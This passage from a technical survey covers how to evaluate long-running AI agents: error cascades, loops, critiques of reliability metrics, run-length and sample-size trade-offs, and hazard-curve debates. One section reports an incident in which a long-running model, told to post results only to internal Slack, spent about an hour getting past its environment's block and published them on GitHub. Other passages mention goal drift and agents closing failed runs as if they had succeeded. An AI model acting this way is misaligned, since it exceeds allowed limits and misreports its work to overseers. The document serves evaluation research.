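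The sums also don't account for the fact that a mistake in real work can change a file or a booking as well as the text in the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value into a plan. They edited the history, left the wrong value in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct.

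One edit changed the history to show, falsely, that the agent had entered the right value, and recovery fell from 50% to 44%. Another left the error visible and added a truthful note identifying the mistake and the right value. Recovery was 66% with this note, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Both edits put the right value in the context, but only the note made clear that the plan still needed fixing. The note also appeared as a user message, which may have given it extra weight. Self-conditioning is therefore a poor reason to delete every trace of an error, since the agent may need that trace to repair the damage.

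### How a wrong value persists

A single corrupted number can spoil the rest of a run even if the model makes no further mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) showed this with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model Qwen3-8B wrote a running count, copied a code, and added two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately and ran the model with its thinking mode off.

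The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one past answer at around step 100 so that the count in the model's history was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. Each later answer would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy, because the model added 1 every time, but wrong when compared with the true count. An evaluator needs both scores to distinguish a model that keeps making mistakes from one that carries a single mistake forward.

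Irrelevant text was enough to cause such an error. When Serval placed a block of unrelated prose and codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Copying and adding showed no clear change. In a shorter follow-up of 200 steps, the same block made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. No runs went wrong when an exact reminder of the last count came before each record. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder after the first error worked less well. The count returned to the right value and held for five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but went wrong again in 4 of those.

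These results come from one small model doing a trivial count, and the reminder came from a program that had the correct number. A real harness can supply such reminders only for values it tracks itself.

Serval's duplicates also show that harder steps can easily be mistaken for declining ability. The error rate for spotting duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200. However, a code last seen 300 steps ago can appear only late in the run, and these distant repeats are harder to recognise. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it got no worse at comparable cases. But it also wrongly reported 39 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with 1 before. Old codes may have started to interfere with new ones, but the context was also longer by then, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

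### Early errors with late symptoms

Early errors in data analysis have many chances to spread because analysts build later results on earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks based on public notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Each task is a conversation of about 33 requests, and the agent's code and variables persist from one request to the next. A request may reuse a definition from many turns back, revise it, or return to an older version.

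The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48% of requests right on average. Accuracy across the models was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. The drop has several causes, because some requests are harder than others. Models got 44% of requests right when the request set up something new, but only 22% when it returned to an earlier version of the analysis. Accuracy was also lower on requests that drew on more earlier turns.

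Xu and colleagues call a failure a cascade error if the agent handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong result it had produced earlier. For instance, an agent might exclude the wrong customers in turn 4 and then correctly average the rest in turn 20. Cascade errors, forgetting relevant information, and choosing the wrong version of the analysis together made up 52% of failed requests for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6, and cascade errors were the largest of the three groups. An AI system assigned the labels, and people who labelled 200 cases without seeing its answers agreed with it on 81.5%.

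These percentages count failed requests, so they overstate how often agents make new mistakes. One wrong filter in turn 4 can make ten later answers wrong and add ten cascade errors to the total. An evaluator measuring how often the agent makes new mistakes should count the wrong filter once, but the total will matter more to a customer who receives the ten wrong answers.

Agents also took fewer steps per request as the tasks went on. Xu and colleagues think this may leave early errors undetected, since the agents explore and check less. But an agent that has already loaded and cleaned the data needs fewer steps, so some of the decline would be expected even from a competent analyst.

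In *Vending-Bench* (2025), which simulates a business, one misunderstanding could ruin a whole run. Typically the agent misread the state of its business, for example by believing an order had arrived before it had. It then got caught up in side issues, repeated itself or abandoned the job. This happened to both strong and weak models, and some runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model tested, failed badly. A full context window did not directly cause these failures, because models usually stopped making progress well after it had filled up.

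Those models are now old. In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with 20 machines and a shared warehouse, four of five agents still did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. The business therefore remains hard for agents to run, but their poor results could come from bad decisions made from the first day as easily as from a derailment partway through the run.

### Contradictions and lost goals

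A count of contradictions can favour the worse run, because a task can require the agent to change its answer. In a task like those from Xu and colleagues, a user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, and later ask what the result would be with a cutoff of 5. The agent should use 5 for that answer and then go back to 10. A checker that compares consecutive answers would find two contradictions in this correct run. If the agent wrongly kept using 5, the checker would find only one and rate the faulty run as more consistent.

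An evaluator can also mistake a sensible change of plan for a lost goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* defines goal drift as behaviour that diverges from the agent's original instructions. A trading agent told to maximise profit may hold cash for a week because it expects prices to fall. This is drift only if the agent keeps holding cash after that reason no longer applies. The evaluator also has to establish that the agent followed the instruction at the start, because ignoring it from the first step isn't drift.

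In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. When they started with a clean history, they mostly kept to that goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift. This looks like self-conditioning applied to goals, except that the bad example came from another model. A good result from a clean start is therefore weak evidence that agents will keep to their goals in a system that passes work from one agent to another.

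*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the model fails to connect it to the right object. The remedy depends on which kind occurred. Suppose an agent has orders never to touch a company's main account. If a summary drops the order, the harness should restore it. If the context contains both the order and the account number but the agent fails to identify that number as the main account, repeating the order may not help. A single drift score can't distinguish these cases, but checking what the context contained when the violation occurred can.

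Agents seem most likely to overlook an instruction when nothing reminds them of it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game in a persistent world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often after many attempts. They did worse with details they had read early on, and sometimes skipped the last steps of a procedure after a long repetitive phase. The runs suggest that agents were less likely to miss a step when a visible counter showed their progress.

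### Loops

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and returns the same result. One agent in the paper had to find online servers on a grid and mark each as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time.

On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs with its full history and in 57% when the harness used compaction. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 compacted histories and either kept or removed the record of the latest call. The model repeated that call 3% of the time with the record and 49% without it. Missing records explain only part of the looping, though, because in a quarter of the compacted runs the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

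Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A hard task can make an agent both loop and fail, so this difference doesn't show that loops cause most of those failures. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its loop rate fell from 57% to 6%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same kind of training raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. For the smaller model, looping was probably more a sign of being stuck than the cause.

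Rules for detecting loops can miss real loops and flag useful repetition. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares the tool name and arguments of the last 20 calls, which catches a looping agent within three repetitions. Because it doesn't compare results, it could flag a coding agent for running the same test command after each edit. Chen and colleagues' rule excludes a repeated call if the result is new, but it still counts an agent as looping if it checks on a slow job twice and reads "still running" both times. Neither rule catches an agent that keeps rewording the same useless search.

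Loops can come from flaws in an agent's software as well as from the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles with no effective limit, such as two agents that can hand a task back and forth forever. A particular run may never trigger such a cycle. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a call even though their context shows that it just failed. It examines the effect of the written record of the call by itself, because earlier work had found that a sentence becomes more likely to recur the more often it appears in the context.

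### The metrics of "Beyond pass@1"

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) proposed four metrics for reliability on long tasks and tested them at an unusually large scale. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. Three of the metrics use only the results of runs. The fourth measures the agent's behaviour during a run but does not detect simple loops.

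The **reliability decay curve** plots success against task length, measured in human time. Average pass@1 fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. This drop doesn't show that agents deteriorate during a run, because the curve compares different tasks. A two-hour task may be harder from its first step. Human time is also a poor guide to an agent's workload. Document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes needed only 4–8 tool calls, while comparable software tasks needed 15–25. Scores on software tasks halved as length increased, while scores on document tasks hardly fell.

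Khanal and colleagues define the curve in terms of pass^k but plot pass@1. They also report that DeepSeek V3's success rate changes by −0.001 with each step up in task length, but the success rates in the same table give a change of −0.047.

The **graceful degradation score** gives partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance, which helps to compare agents that rarely finish a long task. It doesn't show when a run went wrong, because an agent that worked perfectly until it stopped halfway can get the same score as one that made mistakes throughout.

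The **variance amplification factor** is the variance of per-task success rates across long tasks divided by the same variance across short tasks. It measures differences between tasks, although Khanal and colleagues describe it as run-to-run variability and use it to judge whether long tasks make an agent less predictable. Agent B from the pass^k example would have the highest possible variance, 0.25, even though it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. A coin-flip agent's variance would approach 0 with enough runs.

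In practice, the factor depends mostly on the average success rate. If an agent solved every task either always or never, a success rate of m would give a variance of m(1 − m). The ratio of this quantity for long and short tasks comes close to the published factor for most models:

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Ratio of m(1 − m) | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
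| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability, and advise choosing models that combine it with high success on long tasks. But the strong models have high factors because their success falls from near 100% towards 50%, where m(1 − m) is largest. A model that stayed at 94% on long tasks would have a factor of about 1, so the advice would count against it even though it would be the most reliable model.

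The **meltdown onset point** is meant to find the moment when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of those calls that used tool i. The detector reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues list looping over the same calls as a typical symptom of meltdown. But five identical calls have an entropy of 0, so an agent stuck in the simplest loop will never trigger the detector. Alternating between two tools gives at most 0.97 bits, which is also too low.

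An agent exceeds the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. Using one tool twice and three others once each gives an entropy of 1.33 nats, or 1.92 bits. An agent doing ordinary programming produces this pattern when it lists a directory, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file.

This casts doubt on what Khanal and colleagues call the "MOP paradox", the finding that some of the best models melt down most often. On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but at most 4% for any other model. They attribute this to strong models trying ambitious strategies and sometimes calling one tool over and over with small changes, but that behaviour would lower the entropy. The flagged runs may simply be those in which a capable agent used a wide range of tools.

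The harness also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, so the data contain few long exact loops for any detector to find. Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the detector against runs that people labelled as meltdowns, and the columns for its precision and recall are blank. Until someone does, the meltdown rates are best read as a measure of how varied an agent's tool use is.

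## Which failures each design can detect

An evaluator with a budget of 5,000 steps can run an agent 250 times for 20 steps each or 10 times for 500 steps each. The two designs detect very different failures.

### The same budget spent two ways

We use two invented failures as examples. The late failure can't happen in the first 200 steps, perhaps because the harness doesn't compact the context until then. After that, its hazard is 0.002, meaning an agent that hasn't yet failed has a 0.2% chance of failing at each step. The early failure depends only on the agent's first decision, such as which of two databases to open, and the agent decides wrongly in 2% of runs. We assume for now that the evaluator's checks recognise both failures whenever they happen.

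The short runs all stop long before step 200, so no number of them will reveal the late failure. A long run spends 300 steps at risk and survives them all with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55. The chance that at least one of ten long runs fails is therefore

$$1-\left(0.998^{300}\right)^{10} \approx 0.998$$

For the early failure, only the number of runs matters. The chance of seeing it at least once in 250 short runs, and then in 10 long ones, is

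$$1-0.98^{250} \approx 0.99 \qquad\quad 1-0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

The long runs contain 5,000 steps but only ten first decisions.

Choosing a medium length is a poor compromise, because 20 runs of 250 steps would still miss the early failure two times in three. Dividing the budget between short and long runs works much better:

| How the 5,000 steps are spent | Chance of seeing the late failure | Chance of seeing the early failure |
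|---|---|---|
| 250 runs of 20 steps | 0 | 0.99 |
| 20 runs of 250 steps | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 runs of 500 steps | 0.998 | 0.18 |
| 125 runs of 20 steps and 5 runs of 500 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The same problem arises in testing ordinary software. In *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness*, Andrews, Groce and colleagues fed programs random sequences of operations and varied the number of operations between restarts. For a fixed total number of operations, doubling the length of each run halves the number of runs, so it produces more failing runs only if it more than doubles the chance that a run fails. In one program with ten buffers, one buffer overflowed when it received a tenth item. Five operations could be enough to trigger the fault, but runs of 92 operations found it most efficiently. In an early version of a file system for space missions, one fault was likely just after start-up and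 impossible later, so the researchers' usual run length of 1,000 operations was worse than the best length by a factor of more than 100.

Andrews and colleagues suggest starting with short runs and lengthening them until the rate of detected failures drops. This could go badly wrong with an agent that has both invented failures. Lengthening the runs immediately lowers the early failure's rate per step, so the evaluator would see the rate drop and stop well before step 200.

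### What a clean record permits

If n independent runs contain no failure, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the failure rate p at which n runs would have a 5% chance of containing no failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided the series has more than 30 patients.

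If 250 runs of 20 steps all succeed, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1.2% of such runs fail. Ten runs are too few for the rule-of-three approximation used there (3 divided by the number of runs), but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%. An agent that completes ten 500-step runs without failure could therefore still fail one in four runs of that length.

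A clean record supports conclusions only about runs of the length and kind that the evaluator tested, even if the evaluator counts steps instead of runs. With 5,000 clean steps, the limit would be 0.06% per step. An agent with only the late failure would produce 250 clean short runs every time, yet its hazard after step 200 is more than three times that limit.

Detecting rare failures takes a large sample even when each test is short. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful output. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, a collection of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of eliciting no harmful responses. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. An evaluator can often afford 3,000 prompts, but 3,000 long agent runs would be very expensive.

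These limits apply to one kind of failure, or to all kinds lumped together. A developer who fixes each failure as she finds it may care more about the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure she hasn't seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on that chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their limit remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit doesn't, because each check is another opportunity for the limit to be misleadingly low.

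The guarantee requires test sessions that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a known way that the calculation can correct for. Twenty-step tests of an agent that will work for 500 steps don't meet this condition. They contain no data on steps 21 to 500, so the calculation can't correct for the difference.

What a clean record on short tests shows about a long campaign also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous abilities, where the evaluator hopes the agent cannot do the task. The evaluator divides the task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance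 of completing the whole task. If every failed try sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this claim for a campaign of up to 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it for only up to 10. The limits differ because the record is compatible with a success chance of about 9% at each milestone. An agent with those odds will rarely pass all four in a row, but it can easily pass them one at a time over many tries.

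### Why steps in one run are not independent

Counting steps also misleads when the evaluator wants an average, such as the share of steps an agent gets right. Steps in the same run share a context, a set of files and the consequences of early decisions, so a hundred wrong steps may all come from one mistake.

Let r be the correlation between any two steps in the same run, and let σ² be the variance of a single step's score. The average over n runs of m steps then has the variance

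$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent steps the variance would be σ² divided by the number of steps. The effective sample size, the number of independent steps that would give equal precision, is therefore

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The same calculation showed earlier why eight runs of one task give less information than one run each of eight tasks. Survey statisticians use it too. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies it to interviews with women in selected areas, because women in the same area tend to give similar answers.

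At r = 0.1, the ten long runs are equivalent to about 98 independent steps and the 250 short runs to about 1,724. Making the long runs longer would hardly help, because a run of any length is equivalent to at most 1/r independent steps. That limit is ten steps per run here, or 100 for all ten runs.

The true correlation could be much higher than 0.1. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), AI models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones. Repeated ratings differ from steps in a run, so these values don't apply directly to agent runs, but they suggest that an evaluator should estimate r instead of assuming it is small.

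Using a single value of r is also a simplification, since neighbouring steps probably resemble each other more than distant ones. An evaluator can avoid choosing a value by resampling whole runs to calculate the margin of error, as *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) does. With only ten runs, though, the margin will be only a rough estimate.

### The cheapest run length, and when it misleads

If starting a run is expensive, it makes sense to get more steps out of each one. Let a be the cost of a start and b the cost of a step, so that n runs of m steps cost C = n(a + bm). Substituting n = C/(a + bm) into the variance gives

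$$\frac{\sigma^2}{C}\left[\frac{a(1-r)}{m} + ar + b(1-r) + brm\right]$$

Only two of the terms depend on m. Longer runs reduce the term that spreads the cost of a start over more steps, and increase the term for redundant steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives the run length with the lowest variance for the money:

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

Suppose that setting up the environment and having the agent read its task uses as much of the budget as 50 steps. At r = 0.1, the best run length is √(50 × 9), or about 21 steps. An evaluator who follows the formula will therefore choose nearly the same length as the short design, which can never detect the late failure. For 500-step runs to be optimal at this correlation, starting a run would have to use as much of the budget as nearly 28,000 steps.

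Aliaga and Ren get a similar number, about 20 women per area, which is good advice for a household survey because an interviewer can pick women at random and reach any of them without interviewing others first. In a normal agent run, an evaluator can observe step 300 only by running the 299 steps before it. The formula minimises the variance of an average, assuming that results at every position have the same expected value. When failures begin late, that assumption is false, and 21-step runs give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves at the start but miss the later failures.

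The formula also assumes that every step costs the same. Later steps often cost more because the model has to process a longer context, and accounting for this would favour even shorter runs. An evaluator should therefore base the length of some runs on how long the agent will work in real use, and can then use the formula for measurements that don't depend on the position in the run.

### Failures that isolated tasks miss

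Coding benchmarks provide evidence of this problem. Most give the agent a clean copy of a program and one bug to fix. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared this setup with sequences of about three related bugs in the same program. In the isolated condition, the agent started each bug with the official fixes for all earlier bugs already in place, while in the sequential condition it had to build on its own earlier fixes.

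Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in isolation and 36.5% in sequence. The first bug in each sequence starts from the same code in both conditions, so the whole drop should come from the later bugs, whose fix rate would then have fallen by about 33 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues describe two ways an earlier fix caused a later one to fail. Some agents changed files unrelated to the bug, while others changed only the files named in the bug report and left out supporting changes elsewhere. The tests for the earlier bug can miss both problems. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference (36.9%), so the code the agent left behind seems to have mattered more than the text in its context.

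*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with larger pieces of work. Models scored above 80% on isolated development goals, but none scored above 38.03% when it had to pursue a stream of goals in one evolving program. Agents added new features at a steady rate but couldn't stop their changes from breaking existing ones.

Poor results on long tasks can sometimes be predicted from short tests. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time. Even if nothing gets harder along the way, it will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The paper proposes making this prediction from short tests first, then comparing it with the success rate in full runs. A success rate of 10%, about a quarter of the prediction, would point to a problem that the short tests missed, but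 wouldn't identify its cause. This compounding of failures is less of a concern for Jin and colleagues' result because they scored each bug separately, just as turn accuracy scores each turn separately.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures found outside a benchmark. The company gave some employees limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model built to work without supervision for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new evaluations, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

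In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model also published them on GitHub, as the public task instructions asked, although its environment was supposed to block this. It took about an hour to do this, whereas earlier models had given up. An evaluation that stopped each run after ten minutes would have recorded no violation, no matter how many runs it included. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which short tests are also poorly suited to detecting.

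OpenAI concludes that evaluation runs should match real use in both kind and length. That seems right, but OpenAI doesn't establish how much of the problem was due to length. Employees also gave the model real tasks in real environments, and they may have used it for many more hours than the evaluators did. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or hours for either group, so readers can't calculate how likely the old evaluations were to find these failures.

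OpenAI reports that better results on the new evaluations coincided with safer behaviour in later use, but again gives no figures. Evaluations built from incidents are a sensible way to check that known failures don't return, though OpenAI notes that a replay will not always reproduce the original failure. These evaluations offer less protection against failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI accepts this, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that testing must be combined with monitoring.

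### Failures that escape both designs

A failure can be both rare and late. Suppose the agent's first decision is wrong in 2% of runs, as before, but the consequences become visible only after step 200. About five of the 250 short runs will contain the bad decision, but they will look fine. There is only an 18% chance that at least one of the ten long runs will contain it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the evaluator needs 149 runs that all pass step 200, or about 30,000 steps, which is six times her budget. She could find the problem in the short runs she already has by checking the first decision directly, but she would need to suspect that decision beforehand.

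These calculations assume that someone notices the failure. If a check catches the early failure only half of the time, and its misses are random, 250 short runs will reveal it with probability 0.92. If no check tests for it, the probability is 0 for any number of runs of any length. Comparing runs or following them won't help either if the fault is always there, as with a support agent that answers "14 days" every time. Li and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only failures that the labelling can identify.

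Agents don't reliably report such faults themselves. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), AI judges classified the mistakes in failed long runs. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, the agent caught its mistake in only about one run in seven. Typically, the run ended as if the agent had succeeded. An evaluator who relies on the agent's closing message would count these runs as successes, and adding more runs would increase her confidence in an inflated success rate.

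A check can also miss a failure because it examines too small a part of the right run. OpenAI found that every step can seem acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records, to save files in a shared folder, and to make a folder public when a colleague asks for a report. If it does these in order, it may publish the customer records. A tracking design that scores each action separately will rate all 500 steps acceptable, and a repeated-run design that checks only whether the colleague received the report will count 250 successes. To catch the leak, the evaluator has to check the combined effect of the actions, in this case which files became public.

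## Whether the risk of failure rises during a run

The late failure in the invented example had a hazard of zero for the first 200 steps and 0.2% per step after that. For a real agent, nobody knows in advance how the hazard changes during a run, and how far an evaluator can extrapolate from short tasks to long ones depends on that pattern. Researchers have interpreted the same public data as evidence for a constant, a falling and a rising hazard.

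### Hazard and survival

Survival is the probability that an agent has not failed by a given point. If the hazard at step i is hᵢ, the agent survives n steps with probability

$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

If half of all runs survive the first 100 steps and the hazard is constant, a quarter will survive 200. More than a quarter will survive if the hazard falls during the run, and fewer if it rises.

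An evaluator who records the step at which each run fails can estimate the hazard directly. If 200 runs reach step 50 without failing and 4 of them fail there, the estimate for that step is 2%. Multiplying the estimated survival chances of successive steps gives the Kaplan–Meier curve. The method also uses runs that end without failing, counting them as at risk until they stop. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied this method to episodes of up to 20 steps. The event it tracked was the agent's first "claim", which ended the episode.

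The hazard can rise even if the agent never gets worse at anything. In a model described by Wang and colleagues, at each step an agent without an error introduces one with probability q, and an agent with an error repairs it with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. The hazard starts at zero because no run has an error yet, and it rises as more of the surviving runs carry an unrepaired error. With q = 3%, b = 5% and no repairs, it levels off at 3% per step. Raising r to 20% lowers that level to about 0.5%. Self-conditioning could raise the hazard further.

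### METR's success curve

Most of the debate concerns data from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests agents mainly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers two releases, TH1.0 and TH1.1. Each task has a human time, which is either the average time that skilled people took to complete it or an expert's estimate. Agents typically attempt each task eight times, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistical methods. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

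$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the human time, h is the human time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success (its 50% time horizon), and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The result looks like a survival curve, but each point comes from different tasks, and METR did not record when runs failed. METR (2026) also stresses that human time isn't the agent's working time, since agents usually finish much faster than people. A hazard calculated from this curve is therefore a chance of failure per minute of human work.

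### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this hazard is constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, and its chance of failing in the next minute would not depend on how far it had got. Ord explained this by supposing that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

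The hypothesis predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's curve gave 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

People did much better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard with a half-life of 1.5 hours would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, and that the curve may also mix people of different ability.

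Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton concludes that agents become less likely to fail as a run continues, but warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

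In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate falls during a task because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter always improves the fit.

Comparing how well different curves fit doesn't settle whether the risk of failure rises during a run. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of Hamilton's models, and METR's logistic curve fitted better for the other seven. METR found that the two curves predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) ranked models similarly on mathematical problems with an exponential curve and a logistic one.

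The curves differ most at very high success rates, where the data are weakest. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Why the pooled hazard falls when no task's does

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

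| Human time | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Pooled hazard in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 hours | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 3 hours | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 4 hours | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 16% |
| 5 hours | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 13% |
| 6 hours | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 12% |

The pooled hazard falls from 30% towards 10% because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes. Easy tasks account for 64% of the successes at one hour and 97% at six. The hazard doesn't fall on any individual task, though the pooled success rates alone might suggest that the agent gets safer as it works.

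*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to have produced a curve with a falling hazard by accident. Mittal ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task at several lengths. Of the three descriptions compared, a constant hazard per step fit best for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The paper then projects an overall success rate of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100, but a constant hazard that leaves 42% at 8 steps would leave only 4% at 30. The pooled hazard probably falls because the projections average over combinations with very different hazards.

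METR's tasks also differ greatly in difficulty at a given length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human.

Ord described the effect of mixing tasks in a footnote to his 2025 paper, but he does not return to it in his 2026 post. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies it to METR's curves and finds that any curve with β of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. Hamilton's fits have the same problem, because a pooled κ of 0.6 is compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more within the tasks, including values above 1, which mean a rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed in difficulty,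 the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

Readers can estimate β from a model's published 50% and 80% horizons. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β is almost exactly 1.

The same objection applies to claims that the risk rises, such as the one Khanal and colleagues base on their decay curve. They expected success to fall faster than it would under a constant hazard, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But staying confused adds errors to runs that have already gone wrong, and doesn't make a first error more likely.

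### What a second run adds

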